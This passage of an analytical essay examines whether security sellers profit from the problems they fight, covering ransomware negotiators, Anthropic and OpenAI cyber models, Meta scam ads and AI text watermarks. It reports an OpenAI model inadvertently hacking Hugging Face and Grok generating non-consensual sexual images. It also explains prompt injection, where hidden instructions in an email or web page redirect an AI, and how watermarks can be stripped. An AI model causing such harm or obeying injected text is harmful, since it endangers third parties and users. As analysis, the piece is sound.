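Many of ProTraf's potential customers ran Minecraft servers. A large server could earn its owner $50,000 a month, but players quickly moved elsewhere if it went offline. Robert Coelho, vice president of a rival protection company, ProxyPipe, said that ProTraf's owners repeatedly knocked his company offline in 2015 and that many of its customers then switched to ProTraf. He said some switched even though he had told them who was responsible, because they were losing money. Coelho was a competitor, and the guilty pleas don't confirm his account because these attacks came before Mirai.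 If his account is accurate, customers paid the attackers to protect them, as in the racket Tilly described.

Like Krebs's reporting, Dark Reading's (2017) account of the plea agreements describes the men as offering protection to some of the victims they had attacked with Mirai. They also made money by renting out their network of hijacked devices, and a related scheme to generate fake clicks on advertisements brought in bitcoin worth about $180,000. Selling protection may therefore have been a fairly small part of the business.

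Mirai's creators also made the problem worse for people they never tried to sell to. Jha published Mirai's code in September 2016, apparently to make it harder to prove who wrote it. Other criminals then built their own versions, and one knocked Twitter and Netflix offline for many users that October. A court in Alaska spared Mirai's creators prison because they had helped the FBI extensively with other investigations. The Justice Department's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance* lists their sentences as five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution. The Justice Department announced that Jha also had to pay $8.6 million for separate attacks on Rutgers University.

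### Negotiators who worked for the other side

Three employees of security companies committed two different crimes in 2023 with the criminal group behind the BlackCat ransomware. Angelo Martino and Kevin Martin were negotiators at DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg managed responses to attacks at Sygnia.

Only Martino admitted betraying clients. He gave BlackCat information that included the clients' insurance limits. In one case he advised the criminals to keep rejecting his own offers until he found out the client's maximum, according to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*. That client, a hospitality company, had offered $1 million and eventually paid about $16.5 million.

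All three men also attacked companies themselves. Goldberg broke into the networks, Martin stole and locked the data, and Martino handled the negotiations and laundered the money. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports five targets, none of which were the clients Martino betrayed.

| | Leaking clients' positions | Attacking companies |
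|---|---|---|
| Who did it | Martino | Goldberg, Martin and Martino |
| Victims | Five DigitalMint clients already under attack | Five other companies |
| Ransoms paid | About $75.3 million, by all five | About $1.2 million, by one medical company |
| How the men profited | BlackCat paid Martino for the information | They kept 80% and gave BlackCat's managers 20% |

The attacks clearly belong to the fifth grade of conduct, causing the problem. The leaks made an existing problem more expensive and brought the criminals far more money. Martino's 70-month sentence covered both crimes, while Goldberg and Martin got four years each, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

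Prosecutors did not allege that DigitalMint knew of Martino's crimes. The company said he had hidden them from it, and it fired him when it learned of the investigation in April 2025. It would not say whether it had refunded the clients he betrayed.

In an October 2026 case, by contrast, prosecutors accuse a company's owner of basing its business on deception. The Justice Department's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026) describes the charges against Zohar Pinhasi, whose company MonsterCloud advised victims not to pay ransoms and claimed to have its own technology for recovering data. According to the indictment, it had no such technology, and Pinhasi secretly paid the criminals for the decryption key and charged the client much more. In August 2023, he allegedly paid about $8,200 and charged about $150,000.

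Prosecutors allege that he collected more than $19 million from clients in total and paid more than $8 million to criminals. No court has yet ruled on whether this is true. If it is, clients who were trying to avoid funding ransomware gangs unknowingly funded them and gave them a reason to continue. This would be entrenchment even though MonsterCloud attacked nobody.

### Tiversa's disputed evidence

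Security companies have also been accused of inventing evidence of danger. Tiversa, a company in Pittsburgh, searched file-sharing networks for documents that organisations had accidentally leaked, and sold help in dealing with the leaks. In 2008 it told LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, that it had found a file with information on about 9,300 patients. LabMD declined to buy its services. Tiversa later gave information about the file to the FTC, which brought a case against LabMD in 2013 for poor data security.

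Richard Wallace, a former Tiversa employee, testified in 2015 under a grant of immunity. He said that Tiversa had fabricated evidence that the file had spread to identity thieves' computers, and that it had reported companies to the FTC because they refused to become customers. Tiversa's chief executive, Robert Boback, denied this. The FTC's administrative judge believed Wallace and found Boback not credible. The judge dismissed the case that November because the FTC's lawyers had not shown that LabMD's practices were likely to cause substantial harm.

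The FTC's commissioners reversed that decision in 2016. They held that exposing the file on the network was harmful enough, without relying on the disputed evidence of where it had spread. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out their order against LabMD as too vague to enforce. Neither ruling decided whether Tiversa had done anything wrong, because the case was against LabMD.

An employee at LabMD had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which let other users of the network download the file. Part of the danger was real, so Wallace's account, if true, describes exaggeration, the fourth grade. The FTC made the exaggeration more powerful, because a company that turned down Tiversa's offer risked a government investigation as well as a leak. LabMD stopped its laboratory work in early 2014 and blamed the cost of fighting the FTC.

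### Who gets caught

We know only about the offenders who were exposed, and that often depended on luck. Krebs spent months identifying Mirai's creators after they forced his website offline. Coelho was already telling customers about ProTraf in 2015, to little effect. DigitalMint learned about Martino from the Justice Department, about two years after he began leaking information. ProPublica reported in 2019 that MonsterCloud was paying ransoms while claiming to use its own technology, but prosecutors did not charge Pinhasi until seven years later.

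Such delays make it likely that other cases remain hidden, though we can't infer how many. CyberScoop describes Martino's case as extreme and rare. The known offenders were mostly individuals or the owners of very small companies. A two-person company has little reputation to lose, and its owners can agree on a crime without involving anyone else. At a large company, more employees would have to know about a plan to attack customers, so more could report it. But large companies can afford better lawyers, and their size may make it harder to trace a decision to one person.

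Criminal cases also give a distorted picture of how sellers prolong problems, because prosecutors look for fraud and attacks. Charging extra for a log or taking years to change an unsafe default seldom leads to prosecution, even when it affects far more people.

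## AI security and safety tools: makers who also sell the protection

Anthropic and OpenAI build models that can find and exploit flaws in software, and they sell tools based on those models to the people who defend it. Microsoft was in much the same position when it charged customers for logs that could show its own service had failed.

AI firms' security and safety tools address two dangers. One is flaws in other people's software, such as a mistake in a web browser. Many of these flaws are older than the AI models, which have made them much cheaper to find. Only the software's maintainers can repair them for everyone. The other is weaknesses in the models themselves, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI system that reads the text follows them as if they came from its user. Outsiders can filter what reaches a model or limit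 what it can do, but only the company that trains the model can make it better at resisting these attacks.

### What the two companies sell, and to whom

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

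Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million of their use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. That was five times the price of Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, according to Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*.

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current version from $8 and $40, about two thirds less than the preview. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit dangerous work.

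Those safeguards also hinder defenders. Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, so professionals who need more access have to apply for it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. Individuals with a paid plan can apply for the lowest if they prove their identity. The highest is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

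OpenAI's competing offer, Daybreak, combines the company's security models with software that finds and repairs flaws. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* calls it more open than Mythos but "still carefully gated".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Least restricted security models | Mythos, for vetted customers | GPT Cyber models, for verified defenders |
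| Price | Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens in and $40 out | No public price list for Daybreak when Forrester reviewed it |
| Subsidies | Up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing participants | $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others |
| Support for open-source software | Free scans for important projects; $4 million in donations | $17 million in credits and direct support |

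OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives the figures for OpenAI's subsidies. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, because the company is giving away the use of its own model. They can also create paying customers. Former Microsoft employees said the company expected this when it gave federal agencies free security upgrades.

Selective access also gives the two companies influence over the rest of the security industry, because they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. A security firm in Anthropic's programme needs separate approval for each service it sells using the less restricted models. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers instruct the model directly.

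This rule has an obvious safety purpose, since such a product could give unvetted people a way to use the model. But it also limits what competitors can offer, and Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic made the rule to protect that product, it would be blocking someone else's fix, which is the third grade of conduct. There is no public evidence that this was its aim.

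### The "bomb shelter" charge

On a podcast in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of launching Mythos with "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He said such marketing suited people who wanted to control AI themselves, though he accepted that some of the safety concerns were real.

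Altman's company, a competitor, soon did something similar. On 30 April OpenAI restricted its model GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). In September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Altman had issued frightening warnings too. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence (quoted in Platformer, *Sam Altman's second thoughts*).

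None of that makes the charge false. It accuses Anthropic of two things: exaggerating a danger (the fourth grade) and creating it (the fifth).

The price in Altman's joke is misleading, because $100 million was the most Anthropic would give away in credits to all participants combined. At list price, a customer would have had to generate 800 billion output tokens to spend that much. But he was right that Anthropic chose its customers.

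Anthropic gave two main reasons for limiting access to Mythos. It expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon and wanted defenders to repair important software first. It also lacked safeguards good enough for a public release, and planned to test new ones on a less dangerous model. It later released the Fable models with safeguards and gave more organisations access to Mythos, which is consistent with those reasons. But a company that wanted publicity first and sales later might have done the same, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

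The limited release also made Mythos hard to judge. ITPro noted at the time that nobody could establish independent benchmarks for it, but outsiders could check some of the results. Mythos found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and OpenBSD's developers patched it. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) recounts that a single version of Mozilla's Firefox browser included 271 fixes for flaws Mythos had found.

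A group of intelligence agencies, which have nothing to sell, gave a similar warning in June 2026. They said that the timeline was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies also said in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. The letter is weaker evidence than the agencies' statement because some of the signatories sell defences.

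Several security breaches involving advanced AI models had happened before the August letter (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and attacks using AI rose that autumn, so the danger was real. But a restricted model was not the only defence, because ordinary precautions, such as installing updates promptly, work against many attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI.

The other half of Altman's charge is harder to dismiss, and it applies equally to OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI admitted the day before the August letter came out that it could have reacted sooner. OpenAI caused that problem, but there is no evidence that it did so to sell Daybreak.

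Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which is what most customers pay for. If so, the danger is a by-product of that skill, as with the developer in the first section whose model writes fake reviews. Both companies would then have reason to build such models even if nobody bought the protection.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A company that wanted a danger to persist might find flaws and leave them unrepaired. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count that looks bad for Anthropic. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. By 2 November, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers but were not marked as fixed, a repair rate of about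 4%.

Anthropic's own dashboard for the same date shows a rate of 12%.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported without that outside review (included above) | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The figures are from Anthropic (2026). According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the 217 figure covers only flaws that the ledger marks "fixed", while the 629 figure also includes repairs by maintainers who never answered the report. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its analysis with an advertisement, which may explain the harsh tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

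Both counts exclude the flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The programme had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws by October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), so most of its results are not in the public ledger.

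The backlog has an innocent explanation, which is that Anthropic can't publish a new version of someone else's program. It aims to send maintainers reports that a person has checked, with "suggested fixes where we can", and to send no more than they can handle. Checking takes time, and by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

That month it launched OSS Scanner, which scans important open-source projects for free if their maintainers agree to receive reports that no human has reviewed. Maintainers get warnings sooner but have to do more of the checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones.

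The developer known as pancake had a better experience with the scanner's reports on radare2, a program for analysing software. There were 372 reports, and pancake found no false alarms among them. But radare2 is a hobby project with one maintainer, whose own rules call for fixing known flaws within 24 hours.

OpenAI does more of the repair work. In its Patch the Planet programme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check the findings and write patches before maintainers see them. By OpenAI's count, the programme has produced 858 findings and 263 patches, and maintainers have accepted 143. That is 17% of the findings, but the rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI is directly helping only 41 projects.

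AI can't yet take over all of this work. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws in a range of simulated situations. The models seldom succeeded, often because they closed only some of the possible attack routes or changed how the program behaved. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these results may already understate what AI can do.

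Anthropic may gain from the backlog, since a long list of unrepaired flaws makes security tools look necessary. That would be the first grade, gaining while doing nothing. Anthropic could do more to shorten the list. When it launched Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million in use of its own model but only $4 million in donations to organisations that support open-source maintainers.

There is also some evidence of exaggeration. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued flaws, only two of which had been used in attacks. This second result is ambiguous, since a flaw may go unused because it was never very dangerous or because someone fixed it in time.

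The inflated ratings could simply be due to the model's poor judgement. Anthropic's dashboard also lets readers compare Claude's ratings with the maintainers', which suggests the company isn't trying to hide the difference.

### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Sometimes a company withholds its findings entirely, but in July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that it had discovered with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system in use.

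On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced a more serious discovery. Each said it had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, but did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

Because of this secrecy, the public can't check how serious the weaknesses are, so a company could exaggerate them. But according to the two companies, the US government referred to the discoveries in a public announcement on 2 December. The companies are also moving their own systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, which they would be unlikely to do if they had invented the danger.

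The announcement isn't a case of holding back a fix either, because the companies are withholding only the attack. The fix is a set of newer algorithms that the weaknesses do not affect, and the US standards agency, NIST, has already published them. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic, OpenAI and six other companies, including Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft, urged everyone to adopt these algorithms as soon as possible, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Some of the eight may earn money by helping customers switch. That would put them in the first grade, but they would be selling help with a fix that removes the weakness.

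### Do customers pay extra for safer models?

Unlike Microsoft's premium logs, Anthropic's safeguards against misuse are included by default in the models it sells to the public. The price of Mythos 5.2 depends on the amount of text and whether customers choose a faster mode, and Anthropic doesn't charge separately for safeguards. Professionals who want some safeguards relaxed have to apply to its verification programme. In July, Anthropic described the programme as free, but members now need a paid plan or account.

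The safeguards have other drawbacks for customers. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Mythos customers must also normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can watch for misuse. Anthropic also spends money on the safeguards, for example by paying outside researchers who find ways around them.

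Prompt injection is harder to classify because protection against it comes in layers. A developer can train a model to resist hidden instructions, and every customer gets that protection with the model. Filters that inspect text before it reaches the model are easier to sell separately. Amazon and Microsoft, which offer other developers' models through their cloud services, have charged for such filters by the amount of text they check.

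A developer that sold both the model and the filter would face the choice in the theory section's invented example, where the repair was profitable only if buyers could verify it. Resistance to prompt injection is hard to verify, because a model can resist every attack a customer tries and still fail against the next one. But companies that fear prompt injection may not give AI systems access to their email or files at all, and developers would lose far more from that than they could earn from filters.

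Prompt injection may also persist whatever the developers do. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Its persistence is therefore little evidence of motive, and no public document shows either company holding back better training to sell a filter.

The developers sometimes leave weaknesses in their own products unfixed. In February 2026 *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that Anthropic had declined to fix a flaw in the extensions for its Claude desktop program that attackers could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. This is closer to holding back a fix than anything in Glasswing. But a company may decline because it thinks users are responsible for what they install, so the refusal alone doesn't show that it wanted to sell them protection.

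### Promptfoo and the market for testing

Companies that build on AI models can pay for tests that look for security weaknesses. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications by attacking them with prompt injections and other methods. The tool works with models from many developers. OpenAI planned to build it into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and to continue the open-source version.

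The purchase could lead to faster repairs, because the people who find a weakness now work for a company that can retrain the model. But a developer now also owns a tool its customers may use to judge its models. The auditors in Gujarat were at least not owned by the factories they inspected. OpenAI would find it hard to weaken the open-source tests unnoticed, since anyone can read the code, and there is no public evidence that it has tried. For now, the purchase belongs in the first grade.

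Security companies have bought similar start-ups, which sold tests or filters for AI systems. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. The buyers do not train the leading models, so they can't fix prompt injection at its source. They sell protection against it, which puts them in the first grade too.

A start-up that sells only a filter could lose its whole business if developers solved prompt injection. Palo Alto Networks would lose one product among many, so it has less reason to resist a fix, though it also has more money to spend on marketing and lobbying. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners in Glasswing. Companies that depend on an AI developer for access to its best security models might hesitate to criticise flaws in its other products, though this is only a suspicion so far.

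## Moderation, detection and identity checks: who profits from doubt about what is real

A software flaw has a definite fix, but it is less clear what would end people's doubts about whether an advertisement is honest, a person wrote an essay, or an account belongs to a human. Companies offer moderation, detectors and identity checks to manage these doubts, and some can charge for as long as the doubts last. How much they could gain by prolonging the problem depends on whether their income rises as it grows, whether they can affect its size, and whether a cheaper fix exists.

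### Scam advertisements on Meta

Social media companies mostly pay for moderation out of their advertising income. When a fraudster buys ads, the company earns money from ads its moderators are supposed to remove. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The articles, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describe a projection that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. Another document contains an estimate that ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year.

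Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company banned only those rated at least 95% likely to be fraudulent. If the software rates 20 advertisers at exactly 95% and its estimates are accurate, about 19 are fraudsters and one is honest. By setting the threshold at 95%, Meta in effect treats one wrongful ban as about as bad as letting 19 fraudsters carry on. Meta has some reason to be careful, since a ban can ruin a small business that depends on its ads, but most of the harm from the 19 frauds falls on the victims rather than on Meta.

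Meta charged higher prices to suspected fraudsters who fell below the threshold. Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and a suspect had to pay more than an honest business to win. Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one. The company said it aimed to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, the higher prices made it cheaper for Meta to act against fraud and were not a disguised way to profit from it.

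According to other documents, in the first half of 2025 Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, and expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to a document from November 2024, its leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Some large advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes for breaking the rules without losing their accounts.

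Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a "selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but would not provide a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% was a projection, not a hard limit, and denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

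The best evidence that Meta could have done more comes from its business in China, where companies spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on ads aimed at people abroad. In the second half of that year, a special team cut the share of this revenue from banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team after what one document called a "follow-up from Zuck", referring to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the team was always meant to be temporary. He said Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

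Meta's income rose with this problem, and the company had a good deal of control over how large the problem became. It could have checked advertisers more strictly, since consultants it hired found that Google required thorough identity checks in China. Meta's managers weighed the lost revenue when deciding how much fraud to remove, which is holding back a fix, the second grade of conduct. We know this because they wrote it down, as with Intuit's board slides. None of this shows that Meta wanted people to be defrauded.

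### Paid protection from impersonators

Advertisers pay Meta for scam ads, and Meta also sells protection to users. In 2023 it launched Meta Verified, which cost $14.99 a month on phones. Subscribers who proved their identity got a badge, extra monitoring for impersonators and access to customer support.

Users who did not pay could report fraudsters, but this worked badly. The documents in the Pulitzer Prizes' collection include a 2023 estimate that people on Facebook and Instagram filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. In one case, a hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline about a month later. By then a former colleague had lost C$40,000.

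There is no public evidence that Meta neglected users' reports in order to sell subscriptions. By the logic of damaged goods, it did have a reason to leave the free service weak, because people would pay less for protection if ordinary reports worked. But the documents point to other causes of the weak service, including layoffs and a decision to reserve computing power for virtual reality and AI. There are also other reasons to charge a monthly fee, since checking identities costs money and the fee makes it expensive to run thousands of fake accounts.

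In November 2022 Twitter, now called X, began selling its blue tick for $8 a month without checking buyers' identities. This made impersonation easier, because the tick had previously marked accounts that Twitter had verified and people relied on it to recognise impostors. Impostors bought it at once, and one who posed as the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was now free. Twitter suspended sales within days but later resumed them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the tick misled people about which accounts it had verified. X probably made impersonation easier out of carelessness, since the episode embarrassed the company and alarmed its advertisers.

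### Grok's image editing behind a paywall

X also put a dangerous tool behind a paywall. Around the start of 2026, many X users used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress people in photographs. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that researchers had found Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. On 9 January, after widespread condemnation, Grok announced that only paying subscribers could now create and edit images.

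One argument for the paywall is that subscribers might be less willing to break the law because X holds their names and card details. But people who didn't pay could still make images in the separate Grok app (TechSpot, 2026). Clare McGlynn, a law professor who studies online abuse, objected that X had withdrawn the tool from most users instead of acting responsibly (GMX).

Less than a week later, under pressure from regulators in several countries, X and xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit images to undress real people for anyone, including subscribers (Valverde, 2026, *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown*). But TechSpot (2026) wrote that The Verge could still make such images in Britain with free accounts, and that the British regulator Ofcom was continuing its investigation.

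The paywall charged for access to the tool but did not protect anyone from it. X could have profited from the abuse if people subscribed to continue it, but no public figures show how many did. xAI created the danger and was the only company that could change Grok. Its second change, which was at least a partial fix, came within days once governments threatened to act, so xAI could presumably have made it before releasing the tool.

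### How a text watermark works

The maker of an AI model is also in the best position to help people recognise its output. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method it uses, a version of SynthID-Text, which Google developed. The watermark adds no hidden characters. It consists of a pattern in the choice of words:

1. The model works out how likely each possible next word is. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" might be equally suitable.
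2. Software combines a secret key with the preceding few words to give each candidate a number. The numbers look random to anyone without the key.
3. The software uses these numbers to settle the choice. In SynthID-Text, it draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities and runs them through a knockout tournament, in which the candidate with the higher number advances.
4. A detector with the same key later recalculates the numbers for the words in a text and checks whether high ones appear more often than chance would explain.

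A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software labels each candidate word heads or tails, and the watermark raises the share of heads from 50% to 60%. A 200-word passage from the model would contain about 120 heads. Ordinary text of that length would contain at least that many only about three times in 1,000, so a count of 120 would be fairly strong evidence of the watermark. A 50-word passage from the model would contain about 30 heads, but ordinary text of that length would contain at least 30 about one time in ten.

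The method also works only where the model could have chosen different words. There is only one correct way to finish "2 + 2 =", so the answer can't carry a watermark. Code and mathematics leave less choice than essays do, so they are harder to watermark.

An outsider can't add this kind of watermark, because the watermarking software has to act while the model is choosing its words. They could replace words with synonyms afterwards, but that may change the meaning. Companies such as Pangram, which sell detectors for text from many models, don't have the makers' watermark keys, so they look for typical phrasing. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that this puts detection companies in conflict with the makers, who train their models to produce text that resembles human writing. With a watermark, the maker and the detector work together.

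### The watermark OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had a text watermark years before it used one. In August 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had been debating the project for about two years and the tool had been ready for about one. OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* quotes a person familiar with it as saying, "It's just a matter of pressing a button." Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* reports that, according to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text.

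A worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found four-to-one support for a tool to detect AI text. But nearly a third of OpenAI's own customers said a detector would put them off (The Decoder (2024)). The question put to customers was about a case in which ChatGPT had a watermark and a rival did not, according to a passage Willison (2024) quotes in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*.

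*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that a company that adds watermarks before its competitors risks losing users to them. Customers would have less reason to leave if every company added watermarks at once, but no company could bring that about alone. Even a company that wanted to label its text might therefore wait for a law requiring all of them to do so.

OpenAI gave technical reasons for its hesitation in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the watermark highly accurate and resistant to small changes, but said that people could easily remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in English as a second language. It also pointed out that even a low error rate produces many false accusations when people check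 large amounts of text. At 1%, for example, a university that checked 10,000 essays students had written themselves would wrongly flag about 100.

These objections are serious, but they are weaker as reasons for having no watermark at all. A student who copies an essay straight from ChatGPT may not bother to translate it twice. Without a watermark, teachers also turned to outside detectors, which could be much harder on people writing in a second language. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English-language exam. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of them to AI. Newer detectors may do better, but at the time students still risked false accusations without OpenAI's watermark.

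OpenAI did not sell a text detector, so it didn't earn more when people doubted who had written something. Its commercial reason for delay was that some paying customers didn't want anyone to be able to tell that AI had written their text. Holding the watermark back still belongs in the second grade, although the watermark was only a partial fix. The technical objections and the fear of losing customers were both reasons to delay, so the published evidence can't show which one decided the matter.

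### Text watermarks in 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations signed a code of practice on how to comply. Companies had until 2 December to mark the output of older models (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026).

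| Company | Text it marks |
|---|---|
| Google | Output from its consumer Gemini products, since 2024 |
| Anthropic | All text from Claude models released after 2 August 2026, worldwide, with no way to switch the watermark off |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, introduced from October 2026; optional elsewhere for businesses that build on its models |

Mistral, a French developer, published a watermarking method of its own on 2 December, in Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*.

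The reaction to Anthropic's announcement suggests that OpenAI was right to worry about its customers. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of people cancelling their subscriptions. A program that claimed to remove the watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements within a week on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Many users said the watermark would make Claude's writing worse, especially its code.

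Nobody outside Anthropic can test that complaint on Claude, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models. In ordinary prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers the model starts from. In code, it lowered one model's accuracy by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. But the detector did little better than chance on code, so the watermark offered little benefit there.

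OpenAI's new watermark has the weaknesses the company warned about in 2024. With a target of one false alarm per 100 unmarked passages, its detector recognised about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those twice as long. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports another test, in which changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. OpenAI released the watermark despite these limits, which suggests that it did so because of the law. It also chose not to make the watermark a default outside the EU, saying it wanted room to learn from real use.

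Most people still can't check a text for these marks. OpenAI gives access to its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, because of the risk of errors. Anthropic also restricts its detector, though it plans to widen access (Anthropic). These limits may be justified, because anyone with an unrestricted detector could keep rewording a text until it passed. OpenAI offers a free public tool for checking images and audio, which are easier to mark than text (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

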